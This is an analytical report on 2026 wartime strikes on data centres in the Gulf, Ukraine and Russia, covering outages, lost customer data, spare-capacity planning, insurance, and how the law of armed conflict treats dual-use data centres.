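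The two zones were offline for more than 24 hours. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the payments companies Hubpay and Alaan all reported outages. Careem, an app that millions of people in the region use for taxis and deliveries, also had problems, as did Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. Abuwasel adds that many of the companies exposed had no real presence in the Middle East and did not know their work was passing through Amazon's Gulf sites.

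SMEX warns that attacks like these could cut hospitals off from patient records and lead to missed operations or medication errors. It gives no example of this happening in March.

### How much of this was AI

None of these companies reported an outage of a chatbot or another widely used AI model. The UAE has the highest rate of AI use in the world, but the failures its residents noticed were in banking, payments and taxis.

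The main reason is the type of building. Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations distinguishes data centres that host everyday cloud services from those built specifically to train and run AI, though some do both. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, mostly before the boom in generative AI, to serve ordinary business customers. The Gulf's largest purpose-built AI site, Stargate UAE, was still under construction in March. Any Amazon customer that ran its own model in the damaged zones would have lost it along with everything else, but no one has published a figure for these losses.

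The immediate harm to AI was therefore smaller than headlines about Iran bombing "AI data centres" suggest. The strikes did remove computing capacity when there was little to spare. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells Amazon's cloud services, says people do not realise how scarce capacity for inference is. Customers who moved their computing out of the Gulf needed machines elsewhere. But Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and a few damaged buildings are a small part of its network. The more important effects for AI were on what companies and governments were willing to build next.

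### The recovery

Amazon advised customers to move their work to regions outside the Middle East, and waived its charges in the UAE region for all of March. How easily customers could move depended on where they kept their backups. A shop that copied its accounts to Frankfurt every night, for example, could restart there and lose at most a day's entries. But if a shop kept its accounts and its only backup in separate buildings in Bahrain, it could recover them only if Amazon could repair one of those buildings.

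On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover some customers' data. In Bahrain it had given up on recovering anything that customers had stored only in that region. Amazon wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", where "multi-AZ" means spread over several availability zones (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). In the UAE the permanent loss covered data stored only in one of the three zones. Amazon was still working on the other two zones and the equipment they share.

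Amazon said most customers had restarted in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. It did not say how many customers had been unable to restart or how much data was lost, and it has an interest in stressing the successes. It promised an update on restoring its UAE services "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

Some of the customers who lost data may have kept their backups in the same country as the originals because the law required it. Abuwasel explains that Gulf governments increasingly require certain public-sector data to stay inside the country, and that contractors who want government work must also comply. Moving the data abroad in an emergency could break the same rules.

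### Why Iran attacked Amazon

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said that the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state media argued that the American military was using AI systems hosted by Amazon, such as Anthropic's model Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. After the July strike, Iran again cited Amazon's work for American military intelligence.

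Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and Jarnecki and Sylvia write that it hosts the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military. Neither fact shows that the buildings Iran hit were used for military work. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they were, because cloud companies do not publish which customers use which site and can move work between regions. The Guard told state media that it had attacked to identify what role the sites played in helping the enemy, which also suggests that it didn't already know.

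If so, Iran can't have expected much military benefit, and Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest other motives. One is to hurt the Gulf states, which have spent heavily to attract American technology companies and depend on a reputation as calm places to invest. Another is to put pressure on President Trump by driving down those companies' share prices. The strikes also made ordinary people feel the war directly, because some could no longer pay for things or get a taxi.

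The first attack failed to lower Amazon's share price, which rose by about 3% afterwards. Analysts expected customers to start paying for backups in several regions, which would increase Amazon's revenue. The attack disrupted daily life, but only briefly. It is harder to judge whether the attempt to frighten investors worked, because large building projects take years.

Iran soon widened its list of targets. About ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of roughly 30 sites across the region (CNN's count is 29), some of them offices, linked to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. Also in March, the Guard declared that it would treat the regional operations of 18 American technology and AI companies as legitimate targets. *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, names Cisco, HP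 and Intel among them. Whether any of these sites is a lawful target depends on what it does for a military, which a later section covers.

The choice of companies also follows from the Gulf's politics. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. CNN reports that the six Gulf monarchies together pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investment with the United States on similar terms. That gave Iran expensive American-linked targets within range. Chinese companies such as Alibaba have a smaller presence in the region, and none are among the names reported from either list.

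### Strikes on Tehran and Iran's later threats

SMEX, citing civil society groups, reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. CNN mentions only one American attack on an Iranian data centre and describes it as a response to Iran's strikes. Much less is publicly known about the damage in Tehran than about the damage to Amazon's data centres, partly because Amazon has to tell its customers what has happened to their data.

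The Tehran strikes probably came before Iran hit Bahrain again in July, since SMEX's account covers nothing later than April. If they were meant as deterrence by punishment, they did not prevent that attack.

Iran has tried to use data centres for deterrence too. In April its armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which was still under construction. The video included a purported map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, and two people confirmed it to Reuters. DataCentreNews UK reported that Iran had threatened to strike if the United States attacked Iranian energy infrastructure, including power plants and desalination works. No one outside the American government can say whether the threat influenced which targets the United States chose.

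Iran's threats continued after a preliminary agreement to end the war collapsed in June, days after the two sides signed it. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if heavy fighting resumed, according to The Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Less than two weeks later, two senior Iranian security officials described detailed plans to attack undersea communications cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel struck again, according to Reuters' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026).

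An attack on the cables could harm AI services more directly than the strikes on Amazon did. People in Dubai rely on cables like these to use chatbots that run in Europe or America, and cutting enough cables would make those chatbots slow or unreachable even if every chip still worked.

### Who pays for a bombed data centre

Ordinary insurance for property and lost business often excludes war. Companies in the Gulf can buy separate war-risk policies, but these have become harder to get. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers were uncomfortable taking on certain risks, and that some clients were "thinking twice" about going ahead with projects.

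In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, the head of the American power company Constellation, asked who would cover a $20 billion data centre in the Middle East if a $5,000 drone could destroy it. The drone may cost more than that, but even at $50,000 the data centre would cost 400,000 times as much. One drone would also be unlikely to destroy a site of that size. Still, an insurer that thought such a site had a 1% chance of destruction each year would have to charge $200 million a year just to break even on average. It would also worry that one bad week of war could destroy several of the sites it insured, whereas fires in different cities rarely happen together.

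Companies cannot expect the attacker to pay. Abuwasel, a lawyer who practises in the Dubai courts, cites a British telegraph company that lost its claim for compensation in 1923 after the US Navy cut its cables during the 1898 war with Spain. Cloud companies may not be able to pass the cost to their customers either. In 2017 the Dubai courts ruled against an aviation company that had cancelled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the Yemen war. The judges reasoned that anyone who signs a contract during a regional war should foresee military disruption. Abuwasel expects the courts to treat a bombed data centre the same way and make the provider refund its customers, unless the contract explicitly assigns the risk to the customers. This prediction is based on a case about a charter flight, and judges could rule differently on a contract that a cloud company signed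 in peacetime.

### The UAE's revised plans and OpenAI's lease

The most ambitious AI project in the Gulf is the UAE-US AI Campus, which the two governments announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. It is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. G42, an Emirati AI company that the country's national security adviser controls, leads the project, and OpenAI is to train and run models there.

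The UAE's original plan put all the data centres on a single campus of ten square miles. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the plan was being revised (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). They said the first phase would continue with extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering air defences, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling. They were also considering putting some sites underground and military data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or what the changes would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

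If 5 gigawatts were spread over ten equal sites, losing one would remove a tenth of the country's capacity. But the country would have ten places to defend, and interceptors are expensive and scarce. Dispersal also suits inference better than training, because developers want the chips for a training run close together. A dispersed network could, for example, keep chatbots running for Emirati ministries during a war.

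Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are in effect giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat for the Arabian Peninsula, called hardening "vitally necessary". Wray's point applies best to existing buildings, but the UAE has yet to design most of its campus.

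Days after the Reuters story, OpenAI was reported to have paused plans to lease a huge data centre in the UAE following wartime damage to similar sites, according to ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of a Financial Times report. Pausing a planned lease is much cheaper than abandoning a building, so the pause is better evidence of caution than of a decision to leave. OpenAI had just told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported that the company signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and public services, and that regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

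Observers disagree about whether Iran scared investors away. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* argues that the attacks were meant to make global investors nervous and that "it did not work", because the basic reasons for building in the Gulf remain. *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, likewise describes the richest Gulf states pressing ahead. However, Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg, told Axios that the bet on the Gulf as a big AI hub looked like a poor decision in hindsight, and Pure DC has paused all its investment in the region.

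The Middle East Institute is right that construction continued, but "it did not work" is too strong. Iran could make the projects more expensive without stopping them. Insurance, air defences and duplicate sites all add to the cost of computing in a region whose main attractions were cheap land and energy. The Gulf governments can afford to absorb much of this cost, but foreign companies have less reason to because they can build elsewhere.

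By early December workers had finished the first two buildings on the campus, and engineers were starting to test the equipment, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The two buildings will provide 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned total.

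## Strikes on Ukrainian and Russian data centres, autumn 2026

Most customers could restart their services elsewhere after Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, but customers of the companies that Russia and Ukraine attacked had fewer places to do so. Ukraine's drones also hit sites that trained AI models, and the AI assistant stopped working in some Russian homes.

### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

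Russia attacked Ukrainian communications buildings throughout the war, and from mid-September 2026 it concentrated on data centres. About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems after drones hit the city on 23 September, according to a Ukrainian government estimate cited in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026). One provider, Utels, lost power at the data centre that held its core equipment but restored service to most customers within about two hours. Another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network. The attacks on Kyiv that day killed two people and injured at least 43.

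Russian strikes later that week affected two more operators very differently, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). On 25 September Russia damaged a Datagroup data centre, but the company said backup sites kept all its services running. The next day Russia hit a Cosmonova data centre, which the company had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. The damage at Datagroup may have been lighter, so the two cases aren't directly comparable, but backups made the same difference in the Gulf.

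Russia's Defence Ministry said it was striking data centres because they "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". It added that its attacks on Omega Telecom and Kyivstar sites had put Ukrainian soldiers through an involuntary "digital detox" (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). Nobody has independently verified the ministry's similar claims about two sites it said it hit on 23 September. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that the data centres were civilian and that people needed the internet for warnings of incoming missiles. Both governments could be right about how the data centres were used, since the same one can carry military messages and civilian air-raid alerts. The next section discusses whether that makes it a lawful target.

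By 12 October Russia had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres. They mostly connected people to the internet and hosted other companies' systems, and no operator reported losing an AI service.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Ukraine retaliated in October. *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, describes five strikes on Russian data centres in eleven days.

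| Date | Owner and place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, then complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Part of the site stopped |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | The bank reported no disruption |
| 18 October | VK, near St Petersburg | The company reported no disruption |

On the evening of the strike on the data centre in Sasovo, President Volodymyr Zelensky described it as an answer to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters. Until then it had been unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data centre, because a machinery maker that works for the Russian arms industry has workshops next door.

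More than 30 Yandex services were temporarily unavailable, according to *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026), an article for the Russian investigative outlet IStories. People couldn't order taxis or food, read their email or pay with Yandex Pay. In some homes, the company's voice assistant, Alice, and the devices connected to it stopped working. The Associated Press also reported lasting disruption to AI chatbots.

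The failures spread to organisations that rented computing and storage from Yandex, including the supermarket chain Magnit, the burger chain Vkusno i Tochka, news websites and an online psychotherapy service. Commercial courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings. The Insider, another Russian investigative outlet, reported in a headline that diabetes patients had lost access to the apps that monitor their blood sugar. This is more serious than any example from the Gulf, although the headline doesn't establish that anyone fell ill.

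Yandex has not disclosed how many Yandex Cloud customers the strikes affected. The cloud business, which rents out computing, had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). On the weekend of the third strike, Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for drone attacks.

### How much capacity Russia lost

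The three Yandex sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) gives their share of Russia's data centre capacity as roughly 11%. (The article applies the figure to all the sites that Ukraine hit in October, but it comes from a report of 12 October, before the Sberbank strike.)

The real loss was probably smaller, because part of the Kaluga site kept working. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, put that site's design capacity at 63 megawatts and said the strike had disabled several of its modules, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). If Fire Point is right, the two sites that closed completely had about 52 megawatts between them, or 5% of Russia's capacity, and the total loss was between 5% and 11%. The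 lost capacity was small by the AI industry's standards, well below the 200 megawatts of the UAE campus's first two buildings.

Russia had no spare capacity to absorb even this. Customers already wanted 150 to 200 megawatts more than the market could supply, according to *С какими последствиями атак на ЦОДы столкнулись операторы центров* (2026) in the business daily Kommersant. Losing all 115 megawatts would increase that shortage by more than half.

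### Why the damage spread

Losing three of Russia's nearly 200 data centres was enough to close courts and empty taxi ranks. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* attributes this to the market's dependence on Yandex. The usual market-share figures don't show this dependence. Feoktistov reports that five companies hold two-thirds of the commercial data centre market, and Yandex isn't among them because it built its sites for its own use and rents out computing on top. A supermarket and a bank could therefore choose different software suppliers, think they were independent of each other, and both stop working because of a fire at Yandex's Sasovo site.

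Russian law made recovery harder by forbidding companies to store citizens' data abroad. Companies could keep a second copy with another Russian provider, but that copy was probably in range of the same drones, since 80% to 90% of the country's commercial data-centre capacity is in its European part, mainly in Moscow and St Petersburg. Ukraine had moved critical government and other data to servers in allied European countries, which the Associated Press credits with limiting the damage from Russian attacks.

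After the October strikes, Russian companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. A backup site abroad is only useful if it can run without the sites in Russia. Yandex has had servers in Kazakhstan since 2024, but its apps there also had problems after the strike on Vladimir, presumably because they still relied on systems in Russia.

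Yandex had prepared for a smaller emergency, regularly holding drills in which it shut down one of its six data centres and moved the work to the other five. After the third strike it said its cloud platform was in "emergency mode" and advised customers not to rely on switching between its sites. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that Yandex had run out of spare capacity.

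### Planning for accidents and planning for an enemy

A company can pass a one-site drill every time and still fail badly when it loses three sites, because surviving more losses takes more spare capacity. Suppose it has n sites of equal size and normally uses a share u of their capacity, so its work fills n × u sites. If it loses k sites, the remaining n − k can carry the full load only if n × u is no more than n − k, which means u can be at most 1 − k/n. With six sites, the company can normally use up to 83% of capacity if it wants to survive one loss, but only 50% if it wants to survive three.

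Suppose Yandex runs its six sites at 75% of capacity, so that the work would fill four and a half of them. When a drill switches off one site, the other five can handle all the work. When three sites burn, the remaining three can do only two-thirds of it, even if every customer's data has survived. The 75% figure is illustrative, not Yandex's actual load, and the company's sites aren't equal in size.

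The next table adds the cost of each level of preparation and what the company gains from that level if only accidents can happen. It assumes that each of the six sites is out of action 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons such as a burst pipe in one city and a power cut in another.

| Losses the company prepares for | Highest normal use | Capacity needed for 100 units of work | Time per year when accidents exceed the plan |
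|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 83% | 120 | 13 hours |
| Two sites | 67% | 150 | 10 minutes |
| Three sites | 50% | 200 | 5 seconds |

Preparing for two accidents instead of one requires 25% more hardware and prevents almost 13 hours of trouble a year. Preparing for three requires another 33% and prevents ten more minutes. Hardly any board would pay for that, and boards would be right to refuse if accidents were the only danger.

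An enemy, however, chooses which sites fail and when. Ukraine hit three Yandex sites in four days, including the one that Fire Point calls Yandex's largest, before Yandex could repair any of them. Under the table's assumptions, accidents would disable three or more sites at the same time for only ten minutes a year.

Yandex had reason to expect such an attack. Iran had attacked Amazon's sites in March, and some Russian companies were considering moving data east of the Urals as early as 2023, partly because of drone attacks on Moscow. The one-site drills are better evidence about Yandex's engineering than the late change to its terms of service, which Meduza cites to argue that Yandex had never planned for drones. That change is weak evidence because it mostly shows what the lawyers had overlooked.

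An enemy can also attack the providers that customers move to after a strike. Yandex arranged for three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to take in customers who had been left without service. A week later Ukrainian drones hit a VK data centre. VK said everything was working normally, and CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026) counted it as the fifth Russian site attacked in less than two weeks.

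### Lost data and repairs

On 10 November Yandex announced that engineers had restored access to 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud and that the other 2.84% was permanently lost. It attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and to the affected customers having no backups on the platform. The company said customers who had used its backup tools lost no data.

Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) calculates that the loss could amount to 100,000 terabytes, treating the unrecoverable 2.84% as a share of everything in Yandex Cloud. The Moscow Times understood it as a share of the data affected by the strikes, which would make the loss smaller. The percentage measures the volume of lost data, not its importance. Losing a few gigabytes that contain all its customer accounts could harm a company much more than losing old security camera footage.

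Yandex gave its customers an answer that included a percentage after one month, while Amazon's customers in the Gulf waited more than six months and got no figure.

Most services were working again by 11 November, but industry sources told Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment would take up to six months, and most experts quoted by the Associated Press expected repairs to last months or even years. Until the repairs are finished, Yandex has less spare capacity than it had on 7 October, so another strike would probably do more harm than the first. At the end of October the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

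### Sberbank's apparent success

Sberbank is Russia's biggest bank and, along with Yandex, the country's leading developer of AI. Drones hit its data centre in Balakovo on 14 October. Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chief executive, confirmed the attack and said all its systems were "operating normally and without disruption". *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that some commentators saw this as proof that the state-controlled bank protected its sites better than Yandex did. The military blogger Alexander Kots called it "a great example" of what an owner can do to protect its sites.

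A simpler explanation is that few services may have been running at Balakovo, so few could fail, regardless of how good the defences were. The site is Russia's largest data centre, but it was still under construction, and the supercomputer planned for it isn't due to start operating until 2027. Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow.

The bank's account may also be slightly too favourable. In August, President Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*). An operator that admits to serious damage therefore gives the government a reason to step in. Sberbank may have better defences and backups than Yandex, but a strike on an unfinished building is weak evidence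 of either.

### Did the strikes set Russian AI back by years?

All three of Yandex's supercomputers were at sites that closed completely. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. Yandex trains its language models on these machines, so if the fires had destroyed them, Russia would have lost much of its capacity to build new models.

Many people assumed that the damage was severe. On 15 October Meduza republished an article by the science outlet T-invariant as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Its full headline added "by years", and it suggested that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan as early as November. Four specialists told T-invariant they were convinced that the equipment was seriously damaged, because smoke can ruin electronics that flames never reach. Cleaning would take months, and replacing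 Nvidia chips, which Western sanctions prevent Russia from buying openly, could take years. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks put Russia "far behind in the AI race".

Their reasoning about smoke and sanctions was sound, but they were guessing about the supercomputers. Yandex said nothing about the machines until 26 October, when it announced that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them out and was setting them up at new sites (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). They were not yet back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

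Yandex's claim that its most valuable equipment survived is plausible, although the company has an obvious interest in making it and no outsider has inspected the equipment. One estimate from photographs was that fire had destroyed a third of the Sasovo site, so the two supercomputers there could easily have escaped. It would also be odd for Yandex to pack up three wrecked machines and announce that they would soon be training models again, since customers and rivals would notice if no new models appeared.

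If the statement is true, Yandex lost at least several weeks of training to the strikes, plus the time needed to install and test the machines. The delay seems more likely to be months than years. Connor Martin predicted a setback because the chips are hard to replace, but that reasoning mostly doesn't apply if they survived.

Russia was also falling behind in AI for reasons other than the strikes. Chervonenkis, which runs on Nvidia A100 chips released in 2020, ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers in 2021 and 101st by the middle of 2026. Sberbank estimates that Russian models lag the American and Chinese leaders by up to nine months, which seems low. Its chief executive, German Gref, said in September that difficulty buying modern chips was the biggest reason for the lag. Any measurement of the damage from the October strikes would have to separate it from this steady decline.

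The more lasting harm is probably higher costs. Yandex has to repair three sites and Sberbank one, in a market that was already short of chips, electricity and space. Money spent on concrete and netting can't be spent on computing. The strikes have made Russian AI slower and more expensive to develop, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that they set it back by years.

### How Russia is protecting its data centres

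Yandex began by taking down a web page about its supercomputers and blurring its data centres on its online maps, although information about dozens of other Russian sites remained public. Operators elsewhere started putting up anti-drone netting. According to an internal document from the oil company Rosneft, leaked earlier in the year, nets and similar barriers couldn't guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris.

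On 21 October the Ministry of Digital Development announced an industry task force on protecting communications. It had drawn up a list of the most important facilities and was working with the Defence Ministry. A deputy minister, Dmitry Ugnivenko, emphasised duplicate equipment and lines, which let an operator continue "even when critical network nodes are destroyed", or restore service quickly. The state is also offering cheap loans and encouraging companies to build in more regions.

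Recommendations followed a few days later. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) sets out three categories of site:

- K1 sites are strategic, and damage to one would disrupt government functions for at least an hour.
- K2 sites support systems that matter to the economy or society of a region or an industry.
- K3 sites are corporate, and their failure would mainly hurt the company that owns them.

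Russia's Digital Development Ministry has proposed that new K1 sites be built underground or in bunkers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). Existing data centres would be made harder to see from the air and given several layers of defence, and a central office would connect their operators with the army, police and emergency services. The recommendations combine physical barriers with electronic jamming and apply regardless of who owns the site. Providers' prices could rise by as much as 10%.

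Industry representatives told Kommersant that the measures were generally effective, but the categories seem not to account for what went wrong in October. They are based on what would happen if a single site failed. Yandex could cope with losing one, so an official grading its sites individually might reasonably have put each of them in K2 or K3, but the crisis came from losing three within days. A better test would measure how many sites a company can lose before hospitals, courts or payments stop, and would include the customers who rent from it. Ugnivenko's emphasis on duplicates is closer to this approach than the bunkers are.

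Air defence is an even harder problem. Russia has too few systems to cover its huge territory, said Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, and Ukrainian drones have penetrated even the three rings of defences around Moscow. Data centre owners can buy nets, generators and a second site, but not missile batteries. Under the August decree, companies risk a takeover if they fail to protect their sites, even though that protection is partly the government's job.

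### The strikes continued

By 26 October, after hitting VK, Ukraine had also attacked facilities of Russia's Federal Tax Service in the Nizhny Novgorod region. It is less certain whether Ukraine hit more Russian data centres in November.

Russia says that it continued to strike Ukrainian data centres. On 22 November the Russian newspaper AiF reported a drone strike on the server rooms of the company MKM Telecom (AiF's *ВС РФ поразили серверные помещения ЦОД и объекты НПЗ на Украине* (2026)). On 2 December the Defence Ministry announced an overnight attack on a data centre in Dnipro, which it said Ukraine's forces had used to process intelligence and satellite images, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). A day later it reported hitting another in Vyshhorod, just north of Kyiv, which Звезда's *Российские дроны поразили центр обработки данных в Киевской области*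 (2026) also described as serving the Ukrainian military. These are one side's claims and are weak evidence of the damage, but they do show that Russia was still willing to attack data centres eight weeks after Ukraine began to retaliate.

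## When a data centre is a lawful target in war

If the data centre in Dnipro processed intelligence for Ukraine's army, as Russia says, it was probably a lawful target. If it held only the accounts of local shops, attacking it was illegal, however much the loss hurt Ukraine's economy. The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure covers peacetime. In war, the older law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies, and it binds both sides regardless of who started the fighting.

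### The test for a military objective

An army may attack military objectives, but all other objects are civilian and must not be targeted. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets a two-part test for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. This definition also applies to Iran, Israel and the United States, which never joined the treaty. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the definition as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Pentagon's manual uses the same wording.

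In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt applied the test to the March strikes on Amazon. They write that the relevant criteria for a data centre are its current use and its "purpose", which lawyers take to mean its planned use. The threshold for a contribution is fairly low, so much depends on the advantage, which must be concrete rather than speculative. An Amazon building becomes a lawful target only if that particular building serves the armed forces or almost certainly will, so the company's contract with the Pentagon isn't enough.

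A building's importance does not protect it either. In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Schmitt points out that words such as "critical" and "essential" have no legal effect under this test. A desalination plant has the same protection as a toy warehouse and loses it in the same way.

An attacker who doubts whether an object is military must treat it as civilian. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, adds that attackers must do everything feasible to check the target before they strike. Commanders are never completely certain, and Klonowska and Schmitt say that how much doubt is legally acceptable depends on factors such as the value of the target, the chance that the strike will work and the harm to civilians if the commander is wrong.

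Checking what a data centre is used for is unusually hard. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud technology is often opaque "even to providers themselves". Buzatu argues that attackers should not have to ignore military work whenever civilians share the building, because a real contribution to the war would go unrecognised. But letting them treat every shared cloud site as military would, in Buzatu's view, make the presumption in favour of civilians meaningless.

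### Four data centres

Suppose a country at war has four data centres. Its air force uses the northern one to run a model that picks out enemy vehicles in drone video. The model helps the air force find targets, and losing it would slow the air force down, so the building passes both parts of the test.

The southern data centre stores only school records and the land registry, so it is a civilian object even though the government owns it. Even a link to the army would not necessarily change this. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers' personnel files on its park rangers, which contribute nothing to military action.

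The western data centre trained the air force's model two years ago and now trains a shopping assistant. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that past training is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target. This makes sense, because the finished model runs elsewhere, and destroying the data centre that trained it would not take it away from the air force. The Intercept raised the same question about an Amazon data centre in Indiana with 500,000 chips, which Anthropic used in building Claude, a model that the American military reportedly used to speed up its strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that it depends on what the site is doing when it is attacked.

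That protection may not last long. If the western site starts fine-tuning the model the air force is using, it becomes a possible target again. A firm booking to train the next version would probably have the same effect, since planned use counts too. Developers that keep supplying a military with new models may therefore find that few of their training sites stay protected.

The eastern data centre serves the army and civilians at the same time, which makes it a dual-use object.

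### Two views of a shared building

Most lawyers agree that military use of part of a building can make the whole building a military objective. Even then, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm, for example by choosing a different weapon. Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm.

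According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel hold that if an attacker can't hit only part of a building, the whole building is a military objective, so the attacker doesn't have to count damage to the civilian servers inside. The ICRC is the best-known supporter of the other view, that the attacker must still count harm to the civilian parts.

Suppose the eastern data centre has 2,000 servers. The army uses 40 of them to plan its supply convoys, and the rest belong to shops, a university and a film archive. The army keeps copies of its system elsewhere, so a strike would delay the convoys by an hour. The attacker plans to strike at night, when nobody is inside.

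The strike is lawful on the American and Israeli view, because there is no civilian harm to weigh against delaying the lorries by an hour. It is probably illegal on the ICRC's view, under which the attacker must weigh the loss of 1,960 civilian servers against that delay and consider whether hackers could cut off the army's 40 servers instead.

Changing the facts can bring the two views together:

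| Military effect | Civilian effect | Whole building is the objective | Civilian parts still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoys run an hour late | 1,960 servers destroyed | Lawful | Probably illegal |
| Air defences fail for a week | 1,960 servers destroyed | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Convoys run an hour late | 1,960 servers destroyed, and foreseeable deaths because ambulance dispatch fails | Probably illegal | Illegal |

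Under both views, foreseeable deaths and damage outside the building count, as do injuries to civilians inside it. The views conflict only when the strike would be excessive because of the harm to the building's civilian contents.

Much of the disruption people notice after a strike may not count under either view. Klonowska and Schmitt say there is consensus that mere inconvenience doesn't count, but no agreement on whether a system's loss of function ever does. Dubai bank customers' loss of access to their accounts would matter legally only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Of the services that failed after the Yandex strikes, only the blood sugar monitoring apps have an obvious link to injury, and for that injury to count, Ukraine would have had to foresee that the apps depended on those buildings.

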